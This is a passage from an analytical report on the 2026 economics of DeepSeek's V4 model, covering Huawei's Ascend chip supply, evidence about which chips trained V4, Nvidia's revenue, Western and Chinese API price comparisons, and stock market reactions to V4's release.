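Huawei also struggles with consistent quality, and only a fraction of the 950 series' processors and memory stacks meet the target specification, according to Shan and Patel. Huawei sorts both by quality and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors, so it can sell parts it would otherwise throw away. The 950PR that Shan and Patel tested had 128 gibibytes of memory, more than the version TrendForce describes. So a count of 750,000 chips may include many that perform below the headline figures.

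The Next Web estimates that Huawei's total production provides only 3% to 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's. It also cites a projection that the best American chips, now about five times as powerful as Chinese ones, will be 17 times as powerful by 2027. The article doesn't explain the methods behind these numbers, so they are only a rough guide. But even if Huawei produced twice as much as estimated, it could not replace Nvidia outside China.

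Because Huawei is short of chips, extra demand mostly raises its prices. Before V4's release, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had reportedly ordered hundreds of thousands of its new chips, and prices had risen by about 20%, according to TrendForce. Good software for V4 made the chips more attractive, but Huawei couldn't produce many more of them that year. Some of the orders would probably have come anyway, since ByteDance and Alibaba started planning purchases after they received samples in January, a month before Reuters reported on Huawei's early access.

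### Which chips trained V4?

The American official who alleged in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips told Reuters that the chips were in a cluster in mainland China. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs of American chips and claim publicly that it had used Huawei's.

Reports that V4 would run on Huawei's chips were about inference, so they don't contradict the official's claim about training. A company can train a model on one kind of chip and run it on another, as The Next Web pointed out. Some press coverage still suggested the opposite of the official's claim. The same Next Web article, for example, said V4 would prove DeepSeek could succeed "without American hardware at all".

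The training setup section of DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-V4*, gives the amount of text (32 trillion tokens for V4-Flash and 33 trillion for V4-Pro), the batch sizes and the learning rates, but it doesn't name a chip. The report also doesn't claim that DeepSeek trained the models on Huawei's chips. Its tests on both Nvidia and Huawei's Ascend hardware covered only inference and the generation of answers during later training.

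Other technical details point to Nvidia. The report describes how kernels for the backward pass, the stage of training that works out how to adjust each parameter, divide their work among "SMs". These are streaming multiprocessors, Nvidia's name for the main processing units on its GPUs. DeepSeek also built its training system on the one it had used for V3, which it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. DeepSeek therefore very likely trained V4 at least partly on Nvidia's chips. The claim that those chips were Blackwells still rests on one unnamed official, since the H800 has streaming multiprocessors too.

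DeepSeek's earlier experience also makes it unlikely that Huawei's chips did most of the training. The Next Web reported that DeepSeek's planned R2 model was late because training on Huawei hardware kept failing, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei only for inference. In June, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that Chinese chipmakers had done well in inference but were struggling with training, which is far more complex.

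Huawei's chips can handle smaller training jobs. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how engineers used 128 Ascend 910C chips to fine-tune V4-Flash, meaning they trained the finished model further on new examples. The run completed all 800 steps without an invalid result. Each step used 128 examples of up to 8,192 tokens, so the whole run processed at most 839 million tokens. DeepSeek used about 38,000 times as many to train V4-Flash originally. The result is encouraging for Huawei, but it is only weak evidence that thousands of its chips could keep working together for weeks, as a larger run would require.

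The evidence suggests that Chinese developers can already move much of their inference to Huawei's Ascend chips but still want Nvidia's chips to train large models. Losing inference business would still be serious for Nvidia, because an AI company needs more chips for inference as it gains users. Nvidia's advantage in training may also shrink, since Huawei designed the 950DT with training in mind.

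### Orders, licences and the 2027 budgets

In May 2026 Nvidia seemed to get a second chance in China. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping, about ten Chinese companies reportedly received licences to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to Counterpoint Research. If they had used the licences in full, they would have bought about 750,000 chips, the same as the number of 950PRs Huawei planned to ship that year. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, Nvidia would have received almost $19 billion in revenue, about 4% of the roughly $424 billion it was on course to take in over its financial year to January 2027.

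The same calculation gives a rough upper limit on how much business Nvidia could lose to Huawei's 950PR in a year. The true figure is probably much lower, because the calculation treats every 950PR as replacing an H200, even though the H200 is the better chip and Chinese companies could not freely buy it.

There is little sign that Nvidia earned much from the licences. In April its finance chief reported no revenue from H200 sales in China. Both governments had approved shipments, but none had begun because the two sides still disagreed about the conditions. In November Nvidia again left Chinese data-centre computing out of its forecast, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia would probably have included it if it had expected large deliveries.

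That month the US Commerce Department also made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced Nvidia chips abroad. The rule threatened Chinese demand that Nvidia had never included in its China forecasts. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne on 2 December described how China's three largest buyers were changing their plans for 2027.

| Company | Planned change to its Nvidia budget | Chinese suppliers likely to gain |
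|---|---|---|
| Tencent | May move up to half of at least 30 billion yuan | Huawei, Enflame |
| Alibaba | Moving part of a budget larger than Tencent's | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Moving part, amount not reported | Its own chips, Huawei, Cambricon |

Tencent's 30 billion yuan is a little over $4 billion. Half of that is about 0.4% of Nvidia's annualised revenue, based on its forecast for the quarter to January 2027. If Alibaba and ByteDance each planned to spend three times as much as Tencent, and all three companies moved half, they would move about $15 billion, or 3% of that revenue. Nvidia would lose less than this, because part of the money goes to the companies that own the rented data centres. The three companies had not decided how much to move, and were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

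Huawei would get only part of what Nvidia lost. The three companies also buy from other Chinese chipmakers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are developing their own chips. All of these suppliers face a shortage of manufacturing capacity. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has had trouble expanding its output, and Taiwan's TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese chip designers because of the new American rules. Some of the money may not go to any chipmaker, since three of Reuters' sources expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule sets everyone in China back.

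The companies made these changes because an American rule made Nvidia's chips harder to rent, not because of DeepSeek. But DeepSeek's work on Ascend made Huawei's chips a more practical alternative, and without it the companies might have had to accept slower or less reliable services. The report does not mention AMD. Chinese chips compete with its MI308 for inference work, so AMD faces similar pressure, but at the sales level of early 2026 it could lose only about $400 million a quarter.

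### Nvidia's results in November 2026

On 17 November Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion, up 110%. Nvidia's gross margin rose 1.4 percentage points from a year earlier to 74.8%, so any price cuts were too small to hurt profitability. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of data-centre revenue, according to secwatch.observer. Revenue from smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses almost tripled to $47.5 billion.

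Despite these results, Huawei may have taken some business from Nvidia, which might have grown even faster with free access to China. But when customers elsewhere want more chips than Nvidia can supply, losing a Chinese order barely reduces its revenue because another buyer takes the chips. Nvidia was planning for more demand, since it raised its commitments to buy supplies from $279 billion to $390 billion. If demand elsewhere weakened, losing China would matter more.

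Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the quarter to January 2027, 12% more than in the previous quarter. The January quarter is a week longer, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%. Nvidia also expected its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72%. Higher memory prices, which had already worried investors in February, are a possible reason. Competition from Huawei is less likely to be the reason, because Nvidia excluded Chinese data-centre computing from the forecast.

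## Could cheaper Chinese models cut Western AI companies' margins?

Cheap Chinese models probably pushed Western prices down in 2026, but mainly for small, inexpensive models. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest current model by about 90% between July and September. OpenAI and Anthropic charged more for their most powerful widely available models at the end of November than they did when DeepSeek released V4 in April. Lower prices don't necessarily reduce margins, because the cost of running a model of a given quality also falls quickly.

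### How a model seller earns its margin

Developers usually pay per token to use a model through an API, a connection that lets their own programs send requests to the model. Sellers set separate prices for input tokens, which the customer sends, and output tokens, which the model writes. Output costs more because the chips produce it one token at a time. Cached input, text the seller has already processed and stored, is much cheaper than new input.

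The seller first uses this revenue to pay for serving the tokens, which mostly means chips, electricity and data centres. Its gross profit is what remains.

gross margin = (price − serving cost) / price

Training, research and most salaries come out of the gross profit, so a company can have a high gross margin and still lose money.

Suppose a company charges $15 per million output tokens and spends $6 serving them, and a cheaper rival then forces it to cut its price to $12. OpenAI made the same price cut to one of its models in July, but the $6 serving cost is invented.

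| Per million output tokens | Before | Lower price, same serving cost | Lower price, serving cost down 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $15.00 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Serving cost | $6.00 | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| Gross profit | $9.00 | $6.00 | $7.20 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Extra tokens it must sell to earn the same gross profit | | 50% | 25% |

If the price and the serving cost fall by the same percentage, the gross margin stays the same, but the company earns less on each token. Suppose a company charges $15 per million tokens and spends $6 to serve them, for a gross margin of 60%. If both figures fall by 20%, its gross profit drops from $9 to $7.20 per million tokens, and it has to sell 25% more tokens to earn the same total. If training, research and salaries cost $8 per million tokens at the old sales volume, the company goes from a $1 profit to an 80-cent loss per million tokens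 unless it sells more.

Matching DeepSeek's price would be much harder. V4-Pro, the larger version of V4, cost $3.48 per million output tokens at launch. At that price, a company with serving costs of $4.80 per million would lose $1.32 on every million tokens it sold.

### V4's prices beside Western prices

DeepSeek's launch prices come from Apidog's *DeepSeek V4 API pricing*. Prices for that month's OpenAI models come from The Decoder's *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.5, claims a new class of intelligence*, and those for Anthropic's come from AIplusInfo's *DeepSeek V4 pricing and capabilities*. The Gemini prices come from Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, which still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro in late November. DeepSeek's prices from August come from its own *Models & Pricing*, and those for its September model come from Yotta Labs' *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing*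 (2026). The later American prices come from the companies' own pages.

All prices are in dollars per million tokens, without caching. Where two figures appear, the first is DeepSeek's off-peak price and the second is its peak price.

| Period in 2026 | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| April | DeepSeek V4-Pro, launch price | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| April | Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 12.00 |
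| April | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.00 | 25.00 |
| April | OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 5.00 | 30.00 |
| Late April to mid-August | DeepSeek V4-Pro, reduced price | 0.435 | 0.87 |
| From 30 July | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| From 16 August | DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.22 / 0.44 | 0.66 / 1.32 |
| From 16 August | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.66 / 1.32 | 1.98 / 3.96 |
| From 10 September | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 0.15 / 0.30 | 0.60 / 1.20 |
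| From 22 September | OpenAI GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Late November | OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| Late November | Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 |
| From 1 December | Google Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.00 | 20.00 |

At launch, GPT-5.5 cost 8.6 times as much as V4-Pro for output but only 2.9 times as much for input. Gemini 3.1 Pro's input price was 15% higher than V4-Pro's. Headlines usually compare output prices, which overstates DeepSeek's price advantage for customers who send long documents and receive short answers.

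A few days later, DeepSeek offered a 75% discount on V4-Pro until 5 May and cut its cached-input prices to a tenth of their previous level, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75%* (2026). Caixin Global's *DeepSeek cuts flagship AI model prices by 75% as funding round looms* (2026) reported that DeepSeek made the 75% cut permanent in late May, while it was seeking its first outside investors at a valuation of about $44 billion. A company raising money has a reason to show fast growth in users, so the price may have been a poor indicator of DeepSeek's costs.

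The permanent price lasted less than three months. Rai (2026), in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*, reported that peak output prices for both V4 models would rise more than fourfold on 16 August. DeepSeek wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", which suggests that demand had outgrown its computing capacity. The increase was even larger for cached input, which for V4-Pro went from $0.003625 per million tokens in DeepSeek's earlier price list to $0.044 at peak times, about twelve times as much. Agents repeatedly send the same long text, so cached input can make up a large part of their users' bills.

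Other Chinese developers were also charging more. Tencent Cloud had raised its prices twice that year and Zhipu AI three times, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Warns of 'Significant' Price Increase After Undercutting US AI Rivals*. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, cost $15 per million output tokens, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels*. That was more than the price of GPT-5.6 Luna and about half that of GPT-5.5.

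### The claim of a 107-fold gap

In July the German article *DeepSeek erschüttert die KI-Welt* (2026) ("DeepSeek shakes the AI world") stated that exactly the same task cost $30 with GPT-5.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek, a factor of 107. The division is correct, but the comparison is misleading in two ways.

The first problem is that the figures are prices per million output tokens, not per task. The cost of a task also depends on how many input tokens it uses and how long the model's answer is. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* illustrates the difference with usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. GPT-5.5's list prices were double GPT-5.4's, but customers' costs rose by 49% to 92%, partly because the newer model gave shorter answers to long prompts.

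The article also compared OpenAI's flagship with DeepSeek's small model, since $0.28 was the price of V4-Flash. OpenAI's closest equivalent to V4-Flash was GPT-5.6 Luna. After its 31 July update, V4-Flash scored 50 points on an index of model quality from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, one point behind Luna at its highest reasoning setting, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

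The next table shows OpenAI's prices as multiples of DeepSeek's. The last column assumes 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens for each model.

| Comparison | Output price only | Whole task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and V4-Flash, July | 107 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 and V4-Pro, July | 34 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and V4-Flash, before 30 July | 21 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and V4-Flash, early August | 4.3 | 1.9 |
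| GPT-5.6 Luna and V4-Flash, from 16 August, off-peak | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna and V4-Flash, from 16 August, peak | 0.9 | 0.6 |

DeepSeek was much cheaper in July, even in a fair comparison. By mid-August, OpenAI had cut its price and DeepSeek had raised its own, so V4-Flash cost more than Luna during DeepSeek's peak hours. Those hours fall in the Chinese working day, so most American customers could avoid them.

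OpenAI's and DeepSeek's cheapest models have stayed close in price. In September OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Luna at lower prices than DeepSeek's new V4.1-Flash, but DeepSeek charges less for cached input, at $0.003 per million tokens off-peak compared with OpenAI's $0.01. A request like those DeepSeek reported from its own service, with 98,000 input tokens, 97.2% of them cached, costs about 0.17 cents on GPT-6 Luna, assuming a 1,000-token answer. The same request costs 0.13 cents on V4.1-Flash off-peak and 0.26 cents at peak.

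### Why customers might leave, and why many stay

Switching to DeepSeek takes little technical work. Its API accepts requests in the formats that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so a developer may only have to change the API address and model name. Testing whether the new model does the job well enough takes longer.

Customers also don't have to send their data to China, because the models are open-weight and American companies can host them and sell access. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a price comparison by the software company Merge, lists nine sellers of that model, including the American hosts Baseten, DeepInfra and Fireworks AI. DeepInfra's discounted output price was $0.42 per million tokens, 30% below DeepSeek's off-peak price. The research firm TechInsights wrote in April that American start-ups were already building on Chinese open models and that large cloud providers were offering them like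 any other product.

These hosts could hurt Western margins more than DeepSeek does. They paid nothing to train the model, so they can profit by charging only slightly more than their serving cost, while OpenAI and Anthropic need a much larger markup. But hosts don't always compete that hard on price. Yotta Labs, which sells access to V4, charges $0.99 for V4-Pro input and $2.97 for output at all hours. Both prices are halfway between DeepSeek's off-peak and peak prices, which suggests that Yotta Labs based them on DeepSeek's price list. When DeepSeek raises its prices, hosts like Yotta Labs can charge more too.

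Quality is the main reason to pay for a Western model. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) reported that DeepSeek itself put V4 about three to six months behind the best models. The size of the gap depends on how hard the work is. Yotta Labs gives scores for two versions of Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks. On the older version, V4.1-Flash scored 90.6 and OpenAI's more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. On the harder new version, V4.1-Flash scored 31.2, Sol 39.9 and GPT-6 Astra 57.9. Customers gain little from the more expensive models on routine work but may gain a lot on hard problems.

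Security rules also keep some customers away. Australia and Taiwan, for example, barred DeepSeek's service from government use in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge 10% extra to keep processing in a chosen region, so they evidently expect some customers to pay for control over location. Hosting DeepSeek's model in America addresses the worry about where data goes, but not the political risk. The day before V4's release, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, a charge that China's foreign ministry called groundless. If Washington restricted Chinese models, customers who had built products on them would have to switch again.

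DeepSeek couldn't serve every customer that wanted to switch to it. It lists a limit of 500 simultaneous requests for V4-Pro, too few for a large online service. Cheaper tokens may also increase total use enough to help Western sellers too, as Satya Nadella argued in January 2025, citing the Jevons paradox.

A rival that is always a few months behind can still hurt a company's profits, because the company has less time to earn back the cost of a new model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and brings in $200 million of gross profit a month, so the company recovers the cost in five months. If a cheap imitation appears after three months and halves that gross profit, the company needs seven months, and a successor may replace the model before then.

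### How many customers switched

By July the German financial press was calling the trend a second DeepSeek shock. *KI-Machtkampf eskaliert* (2026) ("AI power struggle escalates") described American companies turning to DeepSeek and Z.ai, Zhipu's international name, as costs at OpenAI and Anthropic rose. The article with the 107-fold claim gave the example of Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. One chief executive's decision is weak evidence about American business in general, especially since companies can use a cheap model for simple requests and keep paying OpenAI or Anthropic for the rest.

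V4-Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter in the last week of May, with 3.43 trillion tokens, according to Caixin Global. But OpenRouter's rankings leave out large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and its customers switch models often.

A cheap model's share of tokens also overstates its share of spending. At V4-Flash's prices, 3.43 trillion tokens cost at most $960,000, even if all of them were output. OpenAI took in an average of about $770 million a week in the third quarter. If customers had bought the same tokens from OpenAI as uncached input for GPT-5.5, they would have paid $17 million. That is a better estimate of what OpenAI might have lost, but it is still too high, because many of those developers would have used far fewer tokens at 36 times the price.

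Sales lost to DeepSeek were therefore probably small. Price cuts could cost OpenAI and Anthropic more, because they also apply to customers who never considered leaving.

### DeepSeek's part in the price cuts

On 30 July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. OpenAI attributed the cuts to better efficiency in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, the most powerful model in the family, rewrote some of the software that runs on OpenAI's chips, which helped cut serving costs by 20%. Sol's other experiments made token generation over 15% more efficient. Axios agreed in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) that efficiency had improved, but added that cheap Chinese open-weight models had put more pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

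The efficiency gains fit Terra's price cut better than Luna's. If both gains applied in full to Luna, its serving cost fell by about 30%, but its output price fell by 80%, from $6 to $1.20. OpenAI would avoid a loss at the new price only if the old serving cost was at most about $1.72, which means a gross margin of at least 71% before the cut. Either OpenAI had been earning a very high margin on Luna, it made larger savings than it described, or it accepted little or no profit. Competition would explain the price cut well in the first and third cases.

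*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI in September 2026, gives a baseline for judging how unusual such cuts are. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three and a quarter months. OpenAI similarly claims that Luna matches the best models of a year earlier at about 6% of the cost per task.

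On Epoch AI's trend, the price of a given level of quality falls by a factor of 1.9 to 3.6 over three to six months. DeepSeek measured its lag against GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When V4-Pro launched, GPT-5.4 cost 4.3 times as much for output and 1.4 times as much for input, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 3.4 times as much for output and 1.15 times as much for input. V4-Pro's original discount was therefore not much larger than customers could expect from any model a few months behind. After the 75% cut, its price was well below the trend.

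Luna's price also fell much faster than the trend. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Luna at $6 in early July and its successor at $0.50 on 22 September, a twelvefold drop in about eleven weeks. At Epoch AI's rate, the price would have fallen about 1.7-fold in that time. List prices change in jumps, so the comparison is rough, but technical progress alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Pressure from Chinese models probably explains some of it, but it can't be the only cause, since OpenAI made the second cut after DeepSeek had raised its prices.

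American companies seem to price their top models mainly against one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 both cost $10 for input and $50 for output. Their successors both cost $8 and $40, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. One level down, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, the same as Google's regular prices for Gemini 4 Carbon. DeepSeek charges far less, and the American companies have not tried to match it.

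In April, when V4 should have been most alarming, OpenAI and Anthropic were raising prices and limiting use because they could not meet demand, Gordon reported. A company that cannot meet demand has little reason to fear a cheaper rival until it or its competitors have spare chips.

### Why the chip matters less than the price

Customers pay for tokens and usually don't know or care which chip produced them. The chip affects Western AI companies' margins only through DeepSeek's serving cost and the number of tokens it can supply.

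Even that effect was hard to see in 2026. DeepSeek said in April that it expected V4-Pro to become cheaper once Huawei shipped more Ascend 950 systems in the second half of the year. It made its 75% price cut permanent in May, before those shipments, and did not disclose whether Huawei's supply was a factor, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). It then raised prices in August, when more chips should have been arriving.

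The next price cut came from a change in the model's design. DeepSeek (2026) said in September that V4.1-Flash needed a quarter as much fast memory as its predecessor to store intermediate results, and that it was passing the savings on to customers. Any company hosting the model on suitable chips can benefit from the same design.

### OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's revenue

The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) that OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. OpenAI therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

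Chinese competition can account for only a small part of that loss. If OpenAI had charged 10% more without losing customers, it would have earned another $1 billion and still lost $9.9 billion. Much of its revenue also comes from subscriptions, whose prices OpenAI left unchanged in July.

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in late November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But OpenAI said it was growing rapidly. Price cuts could have held revenue back, as could customers moving to Anthropic or Google, but the total doesn't show whether either did.

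Anthropic's revenue is hard to compare with OpenAI's because Anthropic counts the full value of sales through partners, such as cloud companies that resell its models, which can make its reported revenue much higher. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue included partner sales in the same way, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

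A company's reported gross margin also depends on how it counts sales made through a partner. Suppose a customer pays $100, the partner keeps $20 and serving the model costs $40. A company that counts the full $100 as revenue and the partner's $20 as a direct cost reports a gross margin of 40%. A company that counts only the $80 it receives reports 50%, although both make a gross profit of $40.

Both companies were planning to go public, and Rai reported that DeepSeek's pricing had raised questions about those plans. At its third-quarter costs and sales volume, OpenAI needed to slightly more than double its prices to break even. Cheap open-weight models make it harder to raise prices, especially for routine work, though OpenAI could instead cut costs or sell much more.

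## Why did V4's release in April 2026 not repeat the January 2025 fall?

The Information reported on 3 April 2026 that V4 would run on Huawei's latest chips. American stock markets were closed for Good Friday, so investors could not trade on the news until Monday 6 April. They had also had a weekend to think before the sell-off of 27 January 2025, but this time Nvidia's shares held up. The shares rose about 5%, from about $174 at the end of March to $183 on 9 April, the fourth session after the holiday, according to The National's *Will DeepSeek's new AI model crash Nvidia's $5tn party?* They may have fallen slightly on the Monday, but a fall like the 17% loss of January 2025 is unlikely.

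DeepSeek released the preview of V4 on Friday 24 April. Nvidia's shares were flat before the New York market opened, CP24 reported, and they closed at a record $208.26. At that price Nvidia was worth $5.06 trillion, almost $1 trillion more than Alphabet, the second most valuable company. Nvidia had already passed $5 trillion in October 2025, but its value was down to about $4.75 trillion in late February, so the close on 24 April was partly a recovery.

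Markets were calm on the Friday V4 came out, but that didn't rule out a later fall. The National pointed out that investors had taken about a week to react to R1. American chip shares had a worse day on 5 June, but that was after a weak report from Broadcom and six weeks after V4's release.

### Why Chinese chipmakers rose and Chinese AI developers fell

Share prices moved much more in Hong Kong than in New York on 24 April. Hua Hong Semiconductor rose 15% and SMIC 10%, while the AI developers Zhipu and MiniMax each fell 9%, according to CP24. Blockport's *DeepSeek previews V4; chips rally, Hong Kong AI stocks fall* gives gains of more than 18% for Hua Hong and about 11% for SMIC, probably because it uses prices from a different time of day.

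Huawei has no listed shares, so investors who expected it to sell more chips had to buy shares in other companies. SMIC was the obvious choice because it manufactures Huawei's Ascend chips. Blockport reported that on mainland exchanges Hygon rose more than 10%, and Cambricon and Moore Threads rose 4% to 6%. These three companies design AI accelerators that compete with Huawei's, so investors apparently expected Chinese chipmakers as a group to take enough business from Nvidia for Huawei's rivals to benefit too.

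Hua Hong's gain was the largest, but it is harder to explain because the company mostly makes older kinds of chips, not AI accelerators. It might win orders that SMIC has no room for. More likely, some buyers wanted shares in any large Chinese chipmaker and did not work out how much V4 would add to Hua Hong's sales.

Zhipu and MiniMax fell because they sell the same thing as DeepSeek, and V4 gave their customers a cheaper alternative that anyone could download. Both companies had listed in Hong Kong only in January. Since then, MiniMax's shares had risen to 4.7 times their offer price and those of Zhipu, listed as Knowledge Atlas, to 8 times, according to figures from Gordon. Prices that high depend on years of rapid growth, so even a modest doubt about future customers can lower them by 9%. Analysts at Citi were less worried about DeepSeek's rivals. They did not expect a single winner, CP24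 reported, and thought success would depend on how well each company turned its users into steady revenue.

These moves are almost the reverse of January 2025, when investors sold the companies that supply chips and treated the companies that buy them more favorably. If V4 had persuaded investors that AI needs far fewer chips, shares in SMIC and Cambricon should have fallen too. Their gains suggest that investors treated V4 as news about which companies would supply China's chips. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a Chinese chipmaker could still gain in a shrinking market if it took enough sales from Nvidia.

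As in January 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were not listed, so share prices could reflect little of any damage to them. Zhipu and MiniMax were the closest substitutes that investors could sell.

### What was different in April 2026

| | January 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Investors reacted to R1's low cost a week after its release | The press had expected V4 since 9 January, and reported its use of Huawei's chips by 3 April |
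| Model's rank | R1 was roughly level with OpenAI's o1 | V4-Pro was three to six months behind the best models, by DeepSeek's own estimate |
| Stated training cost | $5.6 million for V3's final run | None |
| Chips used | Nvidia H800s for training | Nvidia's and Huawei's chips for inference; Huawei said its chips did part of the training |
| App downloads | First in Apple's US store | No ranking in the launch reports by CP24, Gordon or The National |
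| Nvidia's valuation | 33 times expected profit | About 28 times, if profit forecasts had not changed since late February |
| Nvidia's shares | Fell 17.0% on 27 January | Closed at a record on 24 April |
| Chinese shares | Some AI-related shares rose by the daily limit | SMIC and Hua Hong rose 10% and 15%, Zhipu and MiniMax fell 9% |

The lack of a training cost figure for V4 probably made a large difference to the headlines. In January 2025, people could compare DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure with Meta's $65 billion budget and feel alarmed, though the comparison was poor. The National had no such figure for V4 and repeated the old one, which it attributed to R1.

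Readers could still roughly estimate V4's training cost. Engineers estimate the calculations in a training run by multiplying the number of parameters active for each token by the number of tokens, then by six. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, compared with 37 billion and 14.8 trillion for V3, so it needed about three times as much calculation. At V3's cost per calculation, the final run would have cost about $16 million. That is still tiny compared with an American technology company's budget, and investors could have drawn the same mistaken conclusion from it as they did in 2025. But DeepSeek didn't publish the figure, and investors rarely start a sell-off over a number they have to work out themselves. The estimate is also somewhat reassuring for chipmakers, because it means that DeepSeek, which is famous for using few chips, used considerably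 more computing for its next flagship.

Press coverage of the chips used to train V4 could have alarmed Nvidia's shareholders more than anything written about R1. The National reported that DeepSeek had trained V4 on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, and quoted Rishav Ganguli, the founder of an Indian AI company, who said the idea that training a frontier model requires Nvidia hardware was "now empirically wrong". Huawei claimed only that its processors did part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller model, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s DeepSeek developing its own AI chip, sources say* (2026). DeepSeek did not disclose what it used for the rest. Investors who believed The National's account had a good reason to sell Nvidia, but too few did to stop the shares from reaching a record.

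The National also exaggerated V4's price advantage, as did Business Today's *Can DeepSeek’s Huawei-powered V4 dent Nvidia’s $5 trillion dominance?* (2026). Both said V4-Pro was about 50 times cheaper than Anthropic's Claude Opus. At the launch prices for output, it was about seven times cheaper.

Investors must have lowered their estimate of Nvidia's long-run growth by much less than the 0.7 percentage points of January 2025, if they lowered it at all. Nvidia's lower valuation alone would not have prevented a sharp fall. The shares traded at 24.5 times expected profit in late February, when the price was about $185. If analysts' forecasts stayed the same, the multiple was about 28 when the price reached $208, close to its level after the January 2025 sell-off. Even at that multiple, another cut of 0.7 percentage points would have lowered the price by about 16%, according to the simple valuation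 formula used earlier for January 2025.

### Had investors already priced in Chinese competition?

The most common explanation is that investors already knew Chinese companies could build good, cheap models. AllMind AI's *China’s AI upstart DeepSeek drops new model*, an automated summary of a news story, reports that analysts thought V4 was unlikely to cause a shock like R1's. Nomura had predicted the same in February. R1 had surprised people who did not expect a Chinese company to match OpenAI. By the time V4 came out, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu had all released strong open-weight models in 2026, Gordon noted, so another one was not much of a surprise.

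The explanation that the news was already in the price could be given for almost any day when a share doesn't move, and it fits badly with what happened in Hong Kong on 24 April. Investors there had read the same forecasts of V4 and knew of its link with Huawei, yet they moved several shares by 9% or more within hours. They evidently learned something from the release, perhaps V4's low price, its quality, or how widely Huawei's systems supported it. American investors received the same information before their market opened. The better explanation for New York is that investors thought the news mattered little to Nvidia, whether or not they had expected it.

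"Priced in" can also mean two things. Investors may have expected Chinese competition to cut Nvidia's profits and marked the shares down in advance, or they may have expected the competition but decided it would do Nvidia little harm. Nvidia's shares rose 76% between the close on 27 January 2025 and 24 April 2026, which suggests the second meaning, although they might have risen further without Chinese rivals.

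Investors had good evidence for the second belief. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had grown by more than half since the spring of 2025, even though those who sold in January 2025 had expected orders to shrink. A second cheap model from the same company gave investors little reason to fear that again. They had also seen that panic selling could be expensive, since anyone who sold at Monday's close in January 2025 and stayed out missed the 76% gain.

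### How much did V4's lag matter?

Another explanation is that V4 was not good enough to alarm investors. R1 had looked equal to the best closed models, but DeepSeek admitted that V4 trailed them by three to six months, and OpenAI widened the gap by releasing GPT-5.5 the same week.

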